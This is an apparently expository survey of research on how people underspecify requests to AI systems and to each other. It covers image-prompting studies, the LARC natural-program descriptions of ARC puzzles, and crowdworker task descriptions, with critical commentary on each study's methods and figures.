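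An omission matters when the receiver can't get the missing part from somewhere else. Miller's wage problem has one gap that a model can fill and one that it can't. A model can supply the multiplication that some students forgot, since there is little else to do with an hourly wage and a number of hours. But the file also lists each employee's deduction for savings bonds, and the request is for "the wages they should receive". For someone who worked 40 hours at $8 and has $10 deducted, the answer is $320 or $310, depending on what the manager meant. Similarly, a model may well have learned how many points a dot is worth in Pac-Man, but if a child has just invented a game in which a frog eats lanterns and "gets more points", the model has to make up a number.

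Unstated exceptions cause the same difficulty. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people each write one of two short programs with the free version of ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. One program suggested meeting times. The instructions said that a suggestion should "respect typical working hours" and avoid existing appointments, but did not say when the working day ended.

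A third of the participants used the model without filling in a form. Another third first filled in a short form covering the goal, the inputs and outputs, the constraints and what would count as acceptable. The rest filled in a longer form that also required them to list edge cases, forbidden behaviour, rules for choosing between equally good results and conditions that must always hold. The short form reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%, and the long one by 47.2%.

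All 72 participants had taken courses in writing software requirements, so they were better prepared than Miller's students or most crowdworkers, whose descriptions also tend to leave out edge cases. They evidently could state many of the missing conditions, but did so only when given a form with a space for them. The size of the effect depends partly on the tests, because Onagh and Nayebi based some of them on rules they considered plausible rather than on the instructions. Failures caused by unsupported assumptions fell by 59.5% with the long form.

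No form guarantees that people will think of everything. After the participants had submitted their programs, Onagh and Nayebi gave those with the meeting task a new rule that no meeting may start after 15:00 on Fridays. Until then, a program that offered 15:30 on a Friday was correct. In an office that had always followed this rule without stating it, the same program would have been wrong from the start, and neither the person who asked for it nor the model would have had any sign of the error. The participants who did not have to spell out such conditions overestimated their programs' scores on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points.

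## Comparisons and measurements: how people describe an image they want

Researchers can't test a picture as they would a written procedure, by running it on new inputs. Two drawings may both satisfy the person who wanted them even if they have no measurements in common. People who describe images can name a property and say how to change it, or they can say what the result should resemble, but neither kind of description is complete.

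### "Randomly vary the thickness like tree branches"

Angert and colleagues collected descriptions of 20 pairs of images, including the circle and the rings, to help build Spellburst, a tool for artists who make pictures by writing code. The participants came from a group of 370 adults in the United States who spoke English as their first language and had filled in a questionnaire about their experience of art.

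Syntactic descriptions, which name a property, are close to the code behind these images. The command strokeWeight(2) sets the thickness of a line, so "increase the stroke weight of the lines" translates almost word for word. Semantic descriptions need more interpretation. There is no command for melting, so when a participant asks for a melting iceberg, somebody has to decide which shapes, colours and movements would look like melting. A combined description names a property and adds a comparison, as in "randomly vary the thickness like tree branches".

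Most of the answers Angert and colleagues print for the circle are messier than these examples. One participant wanted "multiple pencil lines overlapping to create an organic looking shape". "Multiple" and "overlapping" are properties, but neither comes with a number. "Pencil" is a comparison and suggests thin, greyish lines with soft edges. "Organic looking" rules out ruler-straight sides but would fit a leaf as well as a ring. The sentence begins "instead of a circle", so an artist could reasonably drop the roundness that the two images shared.

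Another participant told the artist to stretch the line in and out for "a sort of wave effect" and then copy it many times, inside and outside the original. The artist can tell from the comparison how the line should bend, and from the rest where the copies should go. The artist still has to choose how high the waves are and how dark the lines are, but most choices would probably give something like the target.

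A third answer asks for something "more vibrant and less fluid", with a distressed, slightly frayed quality, blurred lines that overlap, and a black that is closer to grey. "Frayed" suits rough rings well, but "vibrant" usually means brighter or more colourful, which doesn't fit easily with grey. This participant saw something less fluid than a circle, while another looking at the same image thought of ripples. The artist can't see the target, and so has no way to know what either of them means by these words.

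Angert and colleagues report that successful combined descriptions commonly named a visual property and added a simile or metaphor. A plausible reason is that each half removes outputs from R that the other would allow. "Vary the thickness" specifies what to change, but allows lines that swell in the middle or alternate between thick and thin. "Like tree branches" could by itself mean forks, bark or the colour brown. With both, the artist knows which aspect of a tree matters and how the thickness should look. The example is still ambiguous. Branches get thinner towards their tips in a fairly regular way, so "randomly" and "like tree branches" suggest different drawings.

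### How the targets may have shaped the finding

The evidence for the pattern is thin. Angert and colleagues don't report how many descriptions fell into each class or what counted as successful. They used some of the answers as examples for the language model in their tool, so "successful" may only mean that an answer made a good example.

The way they built the targets also matters. They started from a taxonomy of visual changes with three parts:

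- changes to the marks themselves, such as their colour, shape, texture, thickness or waviness
- changes to how the marks sit on the canvas, such as their size, movement, symmetry or the white space around them
- changes to how the marks relate to each other, such as their spacing, repetition, nesting, contrast or layering

Some properties, such as alignment, appear in two parts of the taxonomy. The researchers labelled more than 40 pieces of code-based art with the taxonomy's terms, wrote code for changes that fitted it, and chose 20 representative examples. The taxonomy therefore already had a name for each change that participants saw. Successful descriptions contained a term from the taxonomy, but this is to be expected. If the second image differs from the first mainly in the thickness of its lines, almost any accurate description will mention thickness.

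The similes are more informative because the code didn't require them. But participants were asked for a "style" and told to be as descriptive as possible, which encourages comparisons. People with no art experience, or people writing to a machine, might also use fewer or less apt comparisons.

Length is another possible explanation. A description with both a property and a comparison will usually be longer than one with only one of them, and any extra information might have helped. To separate these explanations, a researcher could take the combined descriptions, delete the comparison from one copy and the property from another, and ask several artists to draw from each version. The test would also need a version that replaces the comparison with some other detail of similar length. Until somebody does this, the pattern is reasonable advice for writing prompts and not much more. It does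 fit the trial of the finished tool, in which artists liked prompts for large conceptual changes but disagreed about their value for small ones.

### Subjects without a style

People who have no target image to match mostly describe a scene. *Prompting AI Art* (Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen, 2023) reports three studies from May and June 2022, when few people had used an image generator.

The first study tested whether people could recognise a good prompt. Fifty-two crowdworkers rated 20 generated images and, separately, the prompts behind them, imagining the image each prompt would produce. Ten volunteers had already unanimously judged half of the images good and half poor. The prompts behind the good images averaged 3.87 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others. The images themselves differed less, averaging 3.70 and 3.39. So people could pick out a promising prompt, although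 their ratings of a prompt and its image were only weakly correlated (0.29).

In the second study, 125 people each wrote three prompts for an AI that makes digital artworks. They had to aim for the most attractive results possible and did not see any images. Their prompts averaged 12.5 words, including 3.27 nouns and 1.65 adjectives, and colours were especially popular. A typical prompt, "beautiful landscape with majestic mountains and a bright blue lake", names a few subjects and gives each one or two properties. People also used comparisons. One writer gave a shiny black horse "eyes like coal", adding a simile to a named colour, much as Angert and colleagues recommend.

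Hardly anyone mentioned an artist, a medium or a style. Experienced users at the time added set phrases, known as prompt modifiers, to control the style of an image or improve its quality, such as "oil painting", "8k" and "trending on artstation" (ArtStation is a website where artists show their work). Only one of the 125 participants used such a phrase deliberately, adding "unreal engine" (a graphics engine for video games) to all three of her prompts. Even the word "artwork" appeared in only 16 of the 375 prompts.

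Oppenlaender and colleagues conclude that people lacked the vocabulary. This is surely right about "trending on artstation", since people don't use that phrase when describing what they want to a painter. It is less convincing for "watercolour" or "cubist", especially since seven in ten of the people who returned for the third study had some education in the arts. They may have had no preference, or not noticed that they had a choice. The study had no target, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

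Fifty participants came back for the third study, looked at five images made from each of their prompts, and tried to improve the wording. They added 538 words and removed 243. Most often they changed adjectives, for example turning "flowers in winter" into "purple flowers in winter". The researchers judged 33% of the revised image sets to be better than the originals, 51% about the same and 15% worse.

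This was a hard test of revision, because participants never saw the results of their changes. Many also had little reason to change anything, since about 55% said the first images had met their expectations. A second box, for things the image should not contain, caused some confusion. One person typed "remove watermark" into it, in effect asking the model not to remove the watermark.

### Nine attempts at the same picture

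Repeated feedback helps, but people use it somewhat haphazardly. In *ArtWhisperer*, Vodrahalli and Zou (2024) recorded 51,026 attempts to reproduce 191 target images in an online game between March and May 2023. After each prompt, players saw the picture made by the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the target. They made about nine attempts per target, and their prompts averaged 20 words.

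Players usually made small changes to their last prompt rather than starting from scratch, even when their first attempts had scored badly. Revisions raised the score 48.6% of the time, left it unchanged 10.2% of the time, and lowered it about 41% of the time.

The average score nevertheless rose from 51.9 for the first prompt to 70.3 for the best one. Part of that rise is automatic, because a player's best attempt can't score lower than their first. Someone who rolls a die nine times will average 3.5 on the first roll and about 5.8 on the best by chance alone. Players were not revising at random, but only about half their revisions succeeded, which suggests that much of the gain came from trying several versions and keeping the best. They may have been better at recognising a good picture than at working out which words would produce it.

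Players' wording did not converge either. Vodrahalli and Zou used a model that represents texts as points in space, with similar texts close together. Players' best prompts were about as spread out as their first ones, and were about as likely to have moved away from the text used to generate the target image as towards it. Many different descriptions can therefore lead to much the same picture. This variety was a serious problem when computers accepted only one name for each command, but an image model can handle a lot of it.

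Players needed more attempts for fantasy scenes and AI-generated art than for cities, nature and famous landmarks. The original prompts for generated art often named artists and styles that most players would not have known, which fits the shortage of style terms in Oppenlaender and colleagues' study. But the model may also have been better at real-world scenes, because it had learned mostly from pictures of the real world.

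These scores correlated only moderately (0.58) with people's own ratings of their pictures. Vodrahalli and Zou also gave participants help that ordinary users don't have, by fixing the model's random starting point for each target at one that could produce an image close to it.

### When the image is a chart

Charts are an unusual kind of image because their properties have agreed names. For *Collecting and Characterizing Natural Language Utterances for Specifying Data Visualizations*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) showed 102 participants ten charts of a dataset and asked what they would say to a system to produce them. The 893 requests included commands, queries and questions. In some, participants named the chart type or how to combine the numbers. In a pilot, participants repeated the word "create" from the instructions, just as people in the virtual-cube study repeated the printed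 names of the changes.

Commands, queries and questions leave different amounts for the system to decide. The command "Make a bar chart of average sales by region" specifies the chart type and the calculation, while the query "sales by region" leaves both open. Someone who asks "Which region sells the most?" may not care what kind of chart they get, as long as it shows the answer.

Leaving a detail out of a request can do more harm with a chart than with a drawing. Suppose the North region made two sales, of $100 and $300, and the South made one, of $250. A chart of total sales puts the North ahead, $400 to $250, but a chart of average sales puts the South ahead, $250 to $200. Both are correct charts of "sales by region", and no simile would help the system choose between them. A manager who sees the wrong one may reward the wrong team. Someone who asks for a drawing of rings can see at once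 if the lines are too dark, but the wrong sales chart looks as convincing as the right one.

### Newer models and longer prompts

The older finding that has held up best is that people tend to make small changes to their prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, analysed the prompts of 1,893 people who tried to reproduce a picture in December 2023. Each person had at least ten attempts with a version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image model, without knowing which version. People using the newer DALL-E 3 reused and refined their previous prompts more than people using DALL-E 2 did.

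Prompt length, however, depends on the model. People wrote prompts that were 24% longer for DALL-E 3 than for DALL-E 2, and the difference grew over successive attempts. The extra words were probably not padding, because nouns and adjectives made up 48% of the text for DALL-E 3 and 49% for DALL-E 2. The 2022 average of 12.5 words is therefore a poor guide to prompt length today.

To find out how much the longer prompts mattered, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. This produced about half of the newer model's advantage. The other half came from how people had changed their prompts while using it. Running the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2 brought no clear benefit. People seem to give more detail when they can see that it affects the image. DALL-E 3's total advantage was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations in similarity to the target.

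Telling people what a model can do may have a similar effect. Kim, Eun and colleagues (2024), in *Journey of Finding the Best Query*, watched 13 people use DALL-E 2 for the first time and found that they wrote more specific prompts after reading a guide to its abilities. By then they had also had some practice, which may explain part of the change. Seeing the output also helps only imperfectly, because image models return a picture even when a prompt contains words they can't interpret, as *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) points out. Users have to notice for themselves that the picture doesn't match the prompt.

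The finding that people leave out style terms is probably the most outdated. Oppenlaender and colleagues expect their study would turn out differently now that many more people have written prompts. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes large collections of users' prompts that contain style tags and stock phrases. But people who contribute to such collections are likely to be keener than average, so their prompts don't show what an occasional user would write. Direct evidence about ordinary users of the image and video models of late 2026 is still scarce. Some newer interfaces also require less writing. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), for instance, users mostly answered visual questions.

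Software now often adds details that the user left out. For a third group of Jahani and colleagues' participants, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, without the user's knowledge. This reduced the newer model's advantage by 58%, because GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined how OpenAI's rewriting changed simple prompts about people from different countries taking part in activities. The rewriting expanded the prompts to almost four sentences on average and sometimes added the word "traditional", which appeared in 23.2% of the rewritten prompts whose images were labelled "impractical", compared with 4.7% of the others.

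Rewriting a prompt can still improve the result for someone with no particular image in mind. Grossman and Koenig (2026), in *VideoGen Model 1*, tested 30 prompts on their own company's video model, and two AI judges scored the videos out of 10. Expanding the prompts creatively, rather than only reformatting them, raised the average score by 0.63 points with one judge and 0.15 with the other, though the smaller gain was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. No people rated the videos, so this is weak evidence about what users would prefer.

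The two rewriting experiments are nevertheless compatible. If someone wants any attractive video of a beach, A is very large, and a video with an invented sunset or flock of gulls will probably fall within it. A is small for someone trying to match a photograph of one particular beach, and adding gulls puts the result outside it. Both people may type "a quiet beach in the evening", and the program that rewrites the prompt can't tell from those words which of them typed it.

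## Descriptions that another person can carry out

One way to test whether a description contains enough information is to give it to someone who has nothing else to go on. *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* reports a large test of this kind. It studies natural programs, which are instructions that one person writes and another can carry out. They are natural because any speaker of the language can follow them without first agreeing on a notation, and they are programs because the result can be checked as right or wrong. "Count the even numbers in this list" can be a natural program, but "paint something cheerful" can't, because nobody could judge the painting right or wrong.

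Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues released the descriptions from this test in *Language-complete Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (LARC)* (2021). "Language-complete" means the words convey the whole task, so a reader doesn't need the examples the writer saw.

### A puzzle made of coloured squares

LARC adds words to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids with squares in up to ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

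One of the puzzles turns a 3 × 3 pattern into a 9 × 9 grid. A smaller version of it, with a 2 × 2 pattern, looks like this (■ is coloured and □ is black):

```
Input       Output

■ □         ■ □ □ □
■ ■         ■ ■ □ □
            ■ □ ■ □
            ■ ■ ■ ■
```

The output has four quarters, one for each square of the input. If a square is coloured, its quarter contains a copy of the whole input. If a square is black, like the one at the top right, its quarter stays black.

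This rule is easier to see than to describe. Ye, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning*, print the beginning of a LARC description of the full-sized puzzle. The writer tells the reader to "create a black 9×9 grid" and copy the input pattern onto it, and adds that the number of copies depends on the number of coloured squares in the input. A description that stopped there would be underspecified, because the reader wouldn't know where to put the copies. A pattern with five coloured squares needs five copies, and there are 126 ways to choose five of the nine places.

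### The describer and the builder

The describer sees the example pairs and fills in three fields: what the reader should expect in the input, the size of the output grid, and how to make the output. For the copying puzzle, they might write that the input is a small coloured pattern on black and that the output is three times as wide and as tall, then explain how to place the copies.

The describer must then solve the puzzle from their own text. Describers passed this check about 75% of the time. Passing shows that the describer had found the rule, but it is weaker evidence that the text is complete, because someone who has just studied the examples can fill a gap in their description from memory without noticing.

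The builder has no such memory, because they get only the description and the new input grid. Builders drew the correct output about 50% of the time.

Some of these failures were probably slips in drawing, since one wrong square makes the whole grid wrong. People also make mistakes when they have the examples; *H-ARC* (2024) cites an earlier estimate, based on 40 ARC puzzles, that they get 83.8% right. The gap between that figure and 50% roughly indicates how much accuracy drops when people work from a stranger's description instead of the examples, although the two figures come from different people and different sets of puzzles.

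A builder can also succeed with a bad description. Suppose a describer writes "put a copy of the pattern in each corner", and the new input happens to have coloured squares in its four corners and nowhere else. The builder draws the correct grid even though the described rule is wrong, and a single test doesn't reveal the mistake.

### What the 88% counts

In all, 323 people took part, and 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%) had at least one description that worked. The 88% is a share of puzzles rather than descriptions, so a puzzle with nine failed descriptions and one successful one counts as much as a puzzle that everybody described well.

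If each attempt at a puzzle succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 87.5% with three attempts at p = 0.5 and 89% with ten attempts at p = 0.2. A figure near 88% is therefore compatible with very different success rates for a single description, depending on how many people try.

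The 88% is good evidence that ordinary language can convey nearly all of these puzzles if enough people write and enough people read. The builders' 50% success rate is more relevant to somebody who types one request and gets one result, but it excludes describers who failed their own check. If 75% of describers pass and half of the builders succeed, the first builder would produce a correct grid in about three in eight attempts to describe a puzzle. The 46 puzzles without a working description may be hard to put into words, or may have needed more attempts.

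### Another reader or another writer

With limited money, the researchers had to decide whether each new participant should test an existing description or write a new one, and for which puzzle.

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Testing one machine uses up coins that the gambler could put into a better one. In LARC, each description is a machine, and giving it to a builder is a pull of the lever. Asking for a new description adds a machine to the row, and each of the 400 puzzles has its own row.

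An invented example shows how much a single result can matter. Suppose half of all descriptions are good and work for 90% of builders, while the other half are bad and work for 10%. A new description has a 50% chance of succeeding with its first builder. If it fails, the chance that it was one of the good ones drops to 10%, and its chance with the next builder is:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If the first builder fails, the next has an 18% chance of succeeding with the same description, against 50% with a new one, so it makes sense to ask for a new description unless writing one costs much more than testing one. If the first builder succeeds, the next has an 82% chance. The money is then better spent on puzzles that don't yet have a working description, apart from perhaps one more test to rule out luck.

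The researchers let a bandit algorithm make these choices, which kept the cost to about a third of their estimate for 20 responses per puzzle. But this selection makes the averages harder to interpret. Difficult puzzles presumably received more attempts than easy ones, which would lower the builders' success rate, while repeated tests of promising descriptions would raise it. The 50% success rate is for the attempts the algorithm chose, and a random sample of descriptions might have done better or worse.

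### Phrases that aren't instructions

To find out what natural programs consist of, the researchers labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions with 17 tags. Four of the tags concern what a phrase does for the reader. The examples here are invented and refer to the full-sized copying puzzle:

- **Procedure** tells the reader to do something: "Draw the small pattern again in each box that belongs to a coloured square."
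- **Framing** sets up the problem, so that the reader knows what they are looking at: "Think of the big grid as nine boxes, one for each square of the small grid."
- **Validation** gives the reader a way to check the result: "You should end up with one small copy for every coloured square."
- **Clarification** goes back over something that the reader might have misunderstood: "By a copy I mean the whole pattern, not just that one square."

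A computer can run a program that contains only procedure. Programmers add comments to explain the code and tests to check it, but the program works without them. A human reader may need the framing and validation phrases to get the procedure right. Suppose a builder misreads the instruction and turns each coloured square into a large solid block. The builder can catch this mistake by checking the validation phrase, because the result contains no small copies. If the builder instead draws the right number of copies in the wrong boxes, the mistake shows up against the framing phrase but not the validation phrase.

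*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* reports that phrases telling the builder what to do (procedure), preparing the builder (framing) and supplying a check (validation) were about equally common. Acquaviva and colleagues infer that people write natural programs expecting that the reader may misunderstand them.

This is plausible, but the form probably accounts for some of the pattern. The first field was for what the reader should see in the input, which amounts to a request for framing. The second was for the size of the output, which a builder can use as a check. Miller's students, who had to write separate steps on separate lines, mostly produced actions. Describers could also read earlier descriptions that had passed the check, and may have picked up their style. The third field would give the best evidence for the inference, because it was only for what to do, and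 people who added a check there did so without prompting from the form.

Assigning the labels also requires judgement. For example, "Create a black 9×9 grid" is a command, but a builder can also use it to recognise that a 6×6 drawing is wrong.

The counts also cannot show that framing and validation help, because all the phrases come from descriptions that worked. The failed descriptions might have contained just as many framing and validation phrases. A researcher could test this by deleting the framing from some successful descriptions and the validation from others, then giving each version to new builders.

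### The program synthesizers of 2021

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program that does what a user wants. For ARC, the synthesizers of the time searched combinations of operations from a narrow, specially designed language, looking for one that turned each example input into its output. The researchers tested whether LARC's descriptions could guide this search.

The best system solved 22 of 183 puzzles, or 12%. Given only the descriptions, without examples, no system solved more than one puzzle, while human builders succeeded about half the time.

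The first reason Acquaviva and colleagues gave was that people used a much wider range of basic ideas than the synthesizers' language contained. If a describer writes that the lines should cross "like a fence" and the language has no operation for a fence, the search has to build one from other operations or fail. The second reason was that people relied on phrases that no computer can execute directly, such as "you should end up with one small copy for every coloured square". A system designed to match each phrase to an operation cannot use a phrase like this.

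### What language models did with the descriptions

Language models removed the first difficulty quite early, because they can write programs in a general language such as Python. In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of the 400 puzzles. It solved 17 when it predicted the output grid directly from the examples, and 45 when it turned LARC's descriptions into Python programs. GPT-4 wrote eight programs for each description, and the researchers ran them on the examples and returned any errors for up to three rounds of correction.

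GPT-4 solved only 19 of the 100 puzzles when it had a person's description but had to produce the grid directly instead of writing a program. The descriptions were worded the same way in both cases, so many of the failures must have come from carrying out the rule, or from having no chance to check the result and try again. GPT-4 also had trouble carrying out its own descriptions. Wang and colleagues found that it had proposed a correct rule for 49 of the puzzles, but it wrote a working program for only 33 when a person picked out that rule for it.

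Even the 45 puzzles don't show what GPT-4 could do from language alone, because it had the examples too. In an appendix, *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* reports another test on LARC's descriptions, in which GPT-4 solved 109 (31%) of the 354 puzzles that had a working description.

People could get more out of the models of that period by describing smaller pieces. In *ANPL*, Huang, Nan and colleagues (2023) had 19 Python programmers tackle the 400 puzzles with GPT-3.5, an even older model. The programmers solved 58.4% with ordinary chat and 75.0% with a tool that let them write the overall structure as code and describe each part in English. They could also inspect each part's inputs and outputs, so they could find the phrase the model had misread and change only that phrase. Unlike LARC's builders, however, they knew what the result should look like.

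These scores are now out of date. By March 2026 the best models had nearly reached human level on the original version of ARC, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). High scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came a little later. The top competition score was 24% in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games whose rules and goals the player must discover. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard setup, and 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

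A high score on ARC shows that a system can infer a rule from examples or by experiment. LARC's builders instead carried out a rule they knew only from another person's words. There seems to be no published test of late-2026 models on that task with LARC's descriptions. A good result would be hard to interpret, because the puzzles and descriptions have been public for years and a model may have learned the answers in training. A fair test would need new puzzles and new people to describe them.

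### Which conclusions still hold

The synthesizers' narrow language is an obstacle only in older systems, but the remedy that Acquaviva and colleagues proposed is still relevant. They argued that a system should learn its basic operations instead of receiving a fixed list. GPT-6 Astra, which came before 6.2, did something like this in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote the workings of unfamiliar games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track them and plan its moves.

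It is less clear how much a machine needs the framing, validation and clarification that people write for each other. Ye and colleagues treat much of LARC's wording as noise. They had a language model shorten the descriptions from an average of 154 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 42, partly because their text encoder accepts only 77, and used the short versions to help train a small vision model. On 400 new puzzles, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 49.75% to 50.62%, a gain of three or four puzzles, but its success rate with two attempts fell slightly. The model never had to carry out a description, so the result doesn't show whether a reader could do so without the deleted phrases.

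Descriptions still need some kind of check. *ARCANA* (October 2026), a benchmark that comes with a system for inferring rules from examples, observes that rules in natural language are often ambiguous or inconsistent. Its system therefore has a model turn each rule into code and run the code on the examples. The examples can catch a misreading, as validation phrases do for a human builder, but a person who asks for something new may have only a description to supply.

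## How often a description contains what is needed

One of LARC's builders may produce a wrong drawing because the description was incomplete or because the builder misread it. To tell these failures apart, Pickering and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen descriptions from each of their two studies. More than half of those from the first study and more than three-quarters of those from the second lacked something the reader needed.

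### From the story to the answer

In the first study, 121 pairs of crowdworkers each worked on four stories chosen at random from a set of 12. Some senders also saw five examples with each story and had to write their own, and some receivers could ask questions.

Senders, working from the stories, got 66% of the test cases right, and receivers, who had only the senders' text, got 52%. The senders' 34-point shortfall from a perfect score was larger than the further 14-point drop for receivers, which suggests that working out the task was a bigger obstacle than explaining it.

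Misunderstanding explains only part of the first loss. Some senders must have understood the story but made arithmetic mistakes, and at least one story was unclear. In that story, senders had to remove the "duplicate individuals" from a list of yodelling contestants, which has the same ambiguity as the instruction about duplicates that Yang, Hu and colleagues discuss. The expected answer for 9, 5, 3, 5 was 9, 3, and a sender who kept one copy of each repeated number would have got all four test cases wrong. With other factors held constant, senders got 2.1 fewer of the four right on this task than on the easiest one, which was adding up the positive numbers in a list.

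Lucky guesses, on the other hand, raise the scores. Four of the 12 tasks have only two possible answers, so someone who guessed on those and failed the rest would still average about 17%.

Pickering and colleagues compare GPT-4's score of 59.8% on the same descriptions with 58.9% for "human receivers", but 58.9% is the average for senders and receivers together. GPT-4 scored about eight points higher than the receivers alone. Half of the tasks were based on a public benchmark that GPT-4 could have seen in training, which may explain some of that lead.

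### What the descriptions left out

In the second study, 95 people each described four of five everyday tasks to GPT-4: working out a bill with special offers, adding surcharges to a shopping cart, updating the format of old data, scheduling shared rooms, and deciding which smart devices in a home are on. Each task takes several steps and has at least one exception.

| Out of 100 descriptions | First study | Second study |
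|---|---|---|
| All the information needed | 45 | 22 |
| Some of it | 22 | 42 |
| None of it | 33 | 36 |
| Conveyed a different task | 31 | 41 |
| Left out a necessary definition | 26 | 25 |
| Included irrelevant information | 18 | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 100, but the same description can also appear in any of the others.

With samples of this size, each count could easily be off by eight or nine. The drop in complete descriptions from 45 to 22 is too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 31 to 41 in the fourth row could be. The second study had harder tasks, used pictures instead of stories, and had a model as the receiver, and any of these differences could have contributed to the drop. About a third of the descriptions in each study contained no useful information.

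Surprisingly few descriptions explained the ordinary cases but left out the edge cases. In the first study, 43 of the 100 descriptions had no useful information about edge cases, and 33 of these had none about ordinary cases either. Only the other ten had some information about ordinary cases. Eleven descriptions were incomprehensible, including one that read "input-0-2-4-6-8", followed by "2-4-6-8" on a new line.

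The counts are still good evidence about crowdworkers' descriptions, because a better model can't change what these people wrote. But the counts depend on what the raters thought was necessary. The raters asked whether a description had enough information for the four test cases, which require less than a procedure that handles every input. They also had to assume that the reader knew some things already. For example, "Report T if the word is a palindrome" is complete only for a reader who knows that a palindrome reads the same backwards.

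People may leave out less when they describe their own problem than when they rewrite a story about someone else's. *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (2025) examines software developers' prompts to ChatGPT while they worked on reported problems in their projects. In conversations about closed problems, 742 of 849 prompts (87%) had no knowledge gap. Conversations about open problems contained 334 prompts with gaps, compared with 107 for closed problems. Missing context was the most common gap in both groups.

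The 87% isn't directly comparable with the 45 complete descriptions in the first study. Developers have more practice at stating technical requirements, and closed problems are the ones that went well. The raters also had no target to compare the prompts with, so they could have missed omissions that caused no visible trouble in the conversation.

### Even numbers and exact change

In the story for the even-numbers task, twins throw a tantrum unless their babysitter gives them equal shares of taffy. The list gives the number of pieces in each bag, and the sender has to convey that the answer is how many of those numbers are even. For 2000, 4003, 10342 and 505431, the answer is 2.

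Senders had to make the story more general, which removed the bags of taffy. This led one receiver to ask about the digits in 1223. A receiver who counted even digits in the list above would answer 12 instead of 2, but nobody would count digits if the story were still about bags of taffy.

A common mistake is to list the even numbers instead of counting them. The receiver is at fault if the description says "how many" and the sender is at fault if it doesn't, but the score is the same either way. Some of the trouble also began before senders wrote the description, since they got 1.1 fewer of the four test cases right on this task than on adding up positive numbers.

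In the exact-change task, a bus passenger has Small $1 bills and Big $5 bills and must pay a fare of exactly Goal dollars. The receiver should report T if this is possible and F if it isn't. One sender instead told the receiver to report T "if you have the exact amount needed". Taken literally, this means that all the passenger's money must add up to the fare. Another sender wrote of "a number of dollars, in the values Small and Big", but never explained that these were counts of two kinds of bill, so a receiver could take them as sums of money that the passenger can divide freely.

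The table applies both misreadings to the four test cases in the study.

| $1 bills | $5 bills | Fare | Correct answer | All the money must equal the fare | Small and Big are sums of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $9 | F | F | F |
| 6 | 1 | $4 | T | F | T |
| 2 | 2 | $8 | F | F | F |
| 5 | 4 | $10 | T | F | F |

The first misreading gets two of the four answers right and the second gets three. A description can therefore convey the wrong task, or leave out what the numbers mean, and still score fairly well. The first misreading is also easy to make. Pickering and colleagues write in their own summary of the tasks that the answer is T if the bills add up to the fare, which contradicts two of the answers they used for marking.

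### Good descriptions, poor readers

When a description in the first study contained everything necessary, GPT-4 got an average of 3.24 of the four test cases right, not far below the senders' 3.53. In the second study, it averaged only 1.6 on complete descriptions, while their senders averaged 3.3. When it wrote a Python program instead of answering directly, it averaged 0.7.

GPT-4's average over all the descriptions in the second study was also about 1.6, so it did no better when it had all the information. Its failures were mostly in carrying out the tasks, so the low scores in that study are poor evidence about the descriptions. Later models probably avoid much of this problem, since they can easily add up a bill with special offers.

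Pickering and colleagues also misreport a comparison of these scores. They write that GPT-4 outscored the sender in 48.7% of cases, then give 16.1% for the same outcome later in the sentence. The first figure must be how often senders beat GPT-4, because senders averaged 54.2% and GPT-4 averaged 39.7%. They tied the remaining 35.3% of the time.

GPT-4 was sometimes good at guessing what was missing. When a description in the second study left out a definition, GPT-4 averaged 1.9 test cases and the sender 1.4. When the goal was unclear, GPT-4 averaged 1.5 and the sender 1.3. The senders' low scores suggest that many of them left something out because they had never understood the task, not because they forgot to write it down.

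As in Miller's wage problem, a reader can fill some gaps and not others. One sender listed a $1 surcharge for members and another surcharge for people without their own bag, but never asked for a total. A reader can easily guess that the sender wanted one. The picture also showed that non-members paid 20% of each item's price. If the description doesn't mention this, no reader could work out that a non-member owes $2 on a $10 item.

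*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 303 sequences of prompts in which students who had taken one programming course tried to get an early code-writing model to produce a small program. Experienced teachers listed the facts that each task required, usually three to six, and checked which of them each prompt contained. The final prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it had every fact and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The 40% overstates how well incomplete descriptions worked, because some students had put the answers to the tests into their prompts.

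In one task, the program had to calculate a grocery bill with tax. The groceries cost $14.43 and the tax was 7%, so the total was $15.4401, but the test expected 15.44. One student's first prompt described the whole calculation and failed. The second added that the result should have two decimal places, and succeeded.

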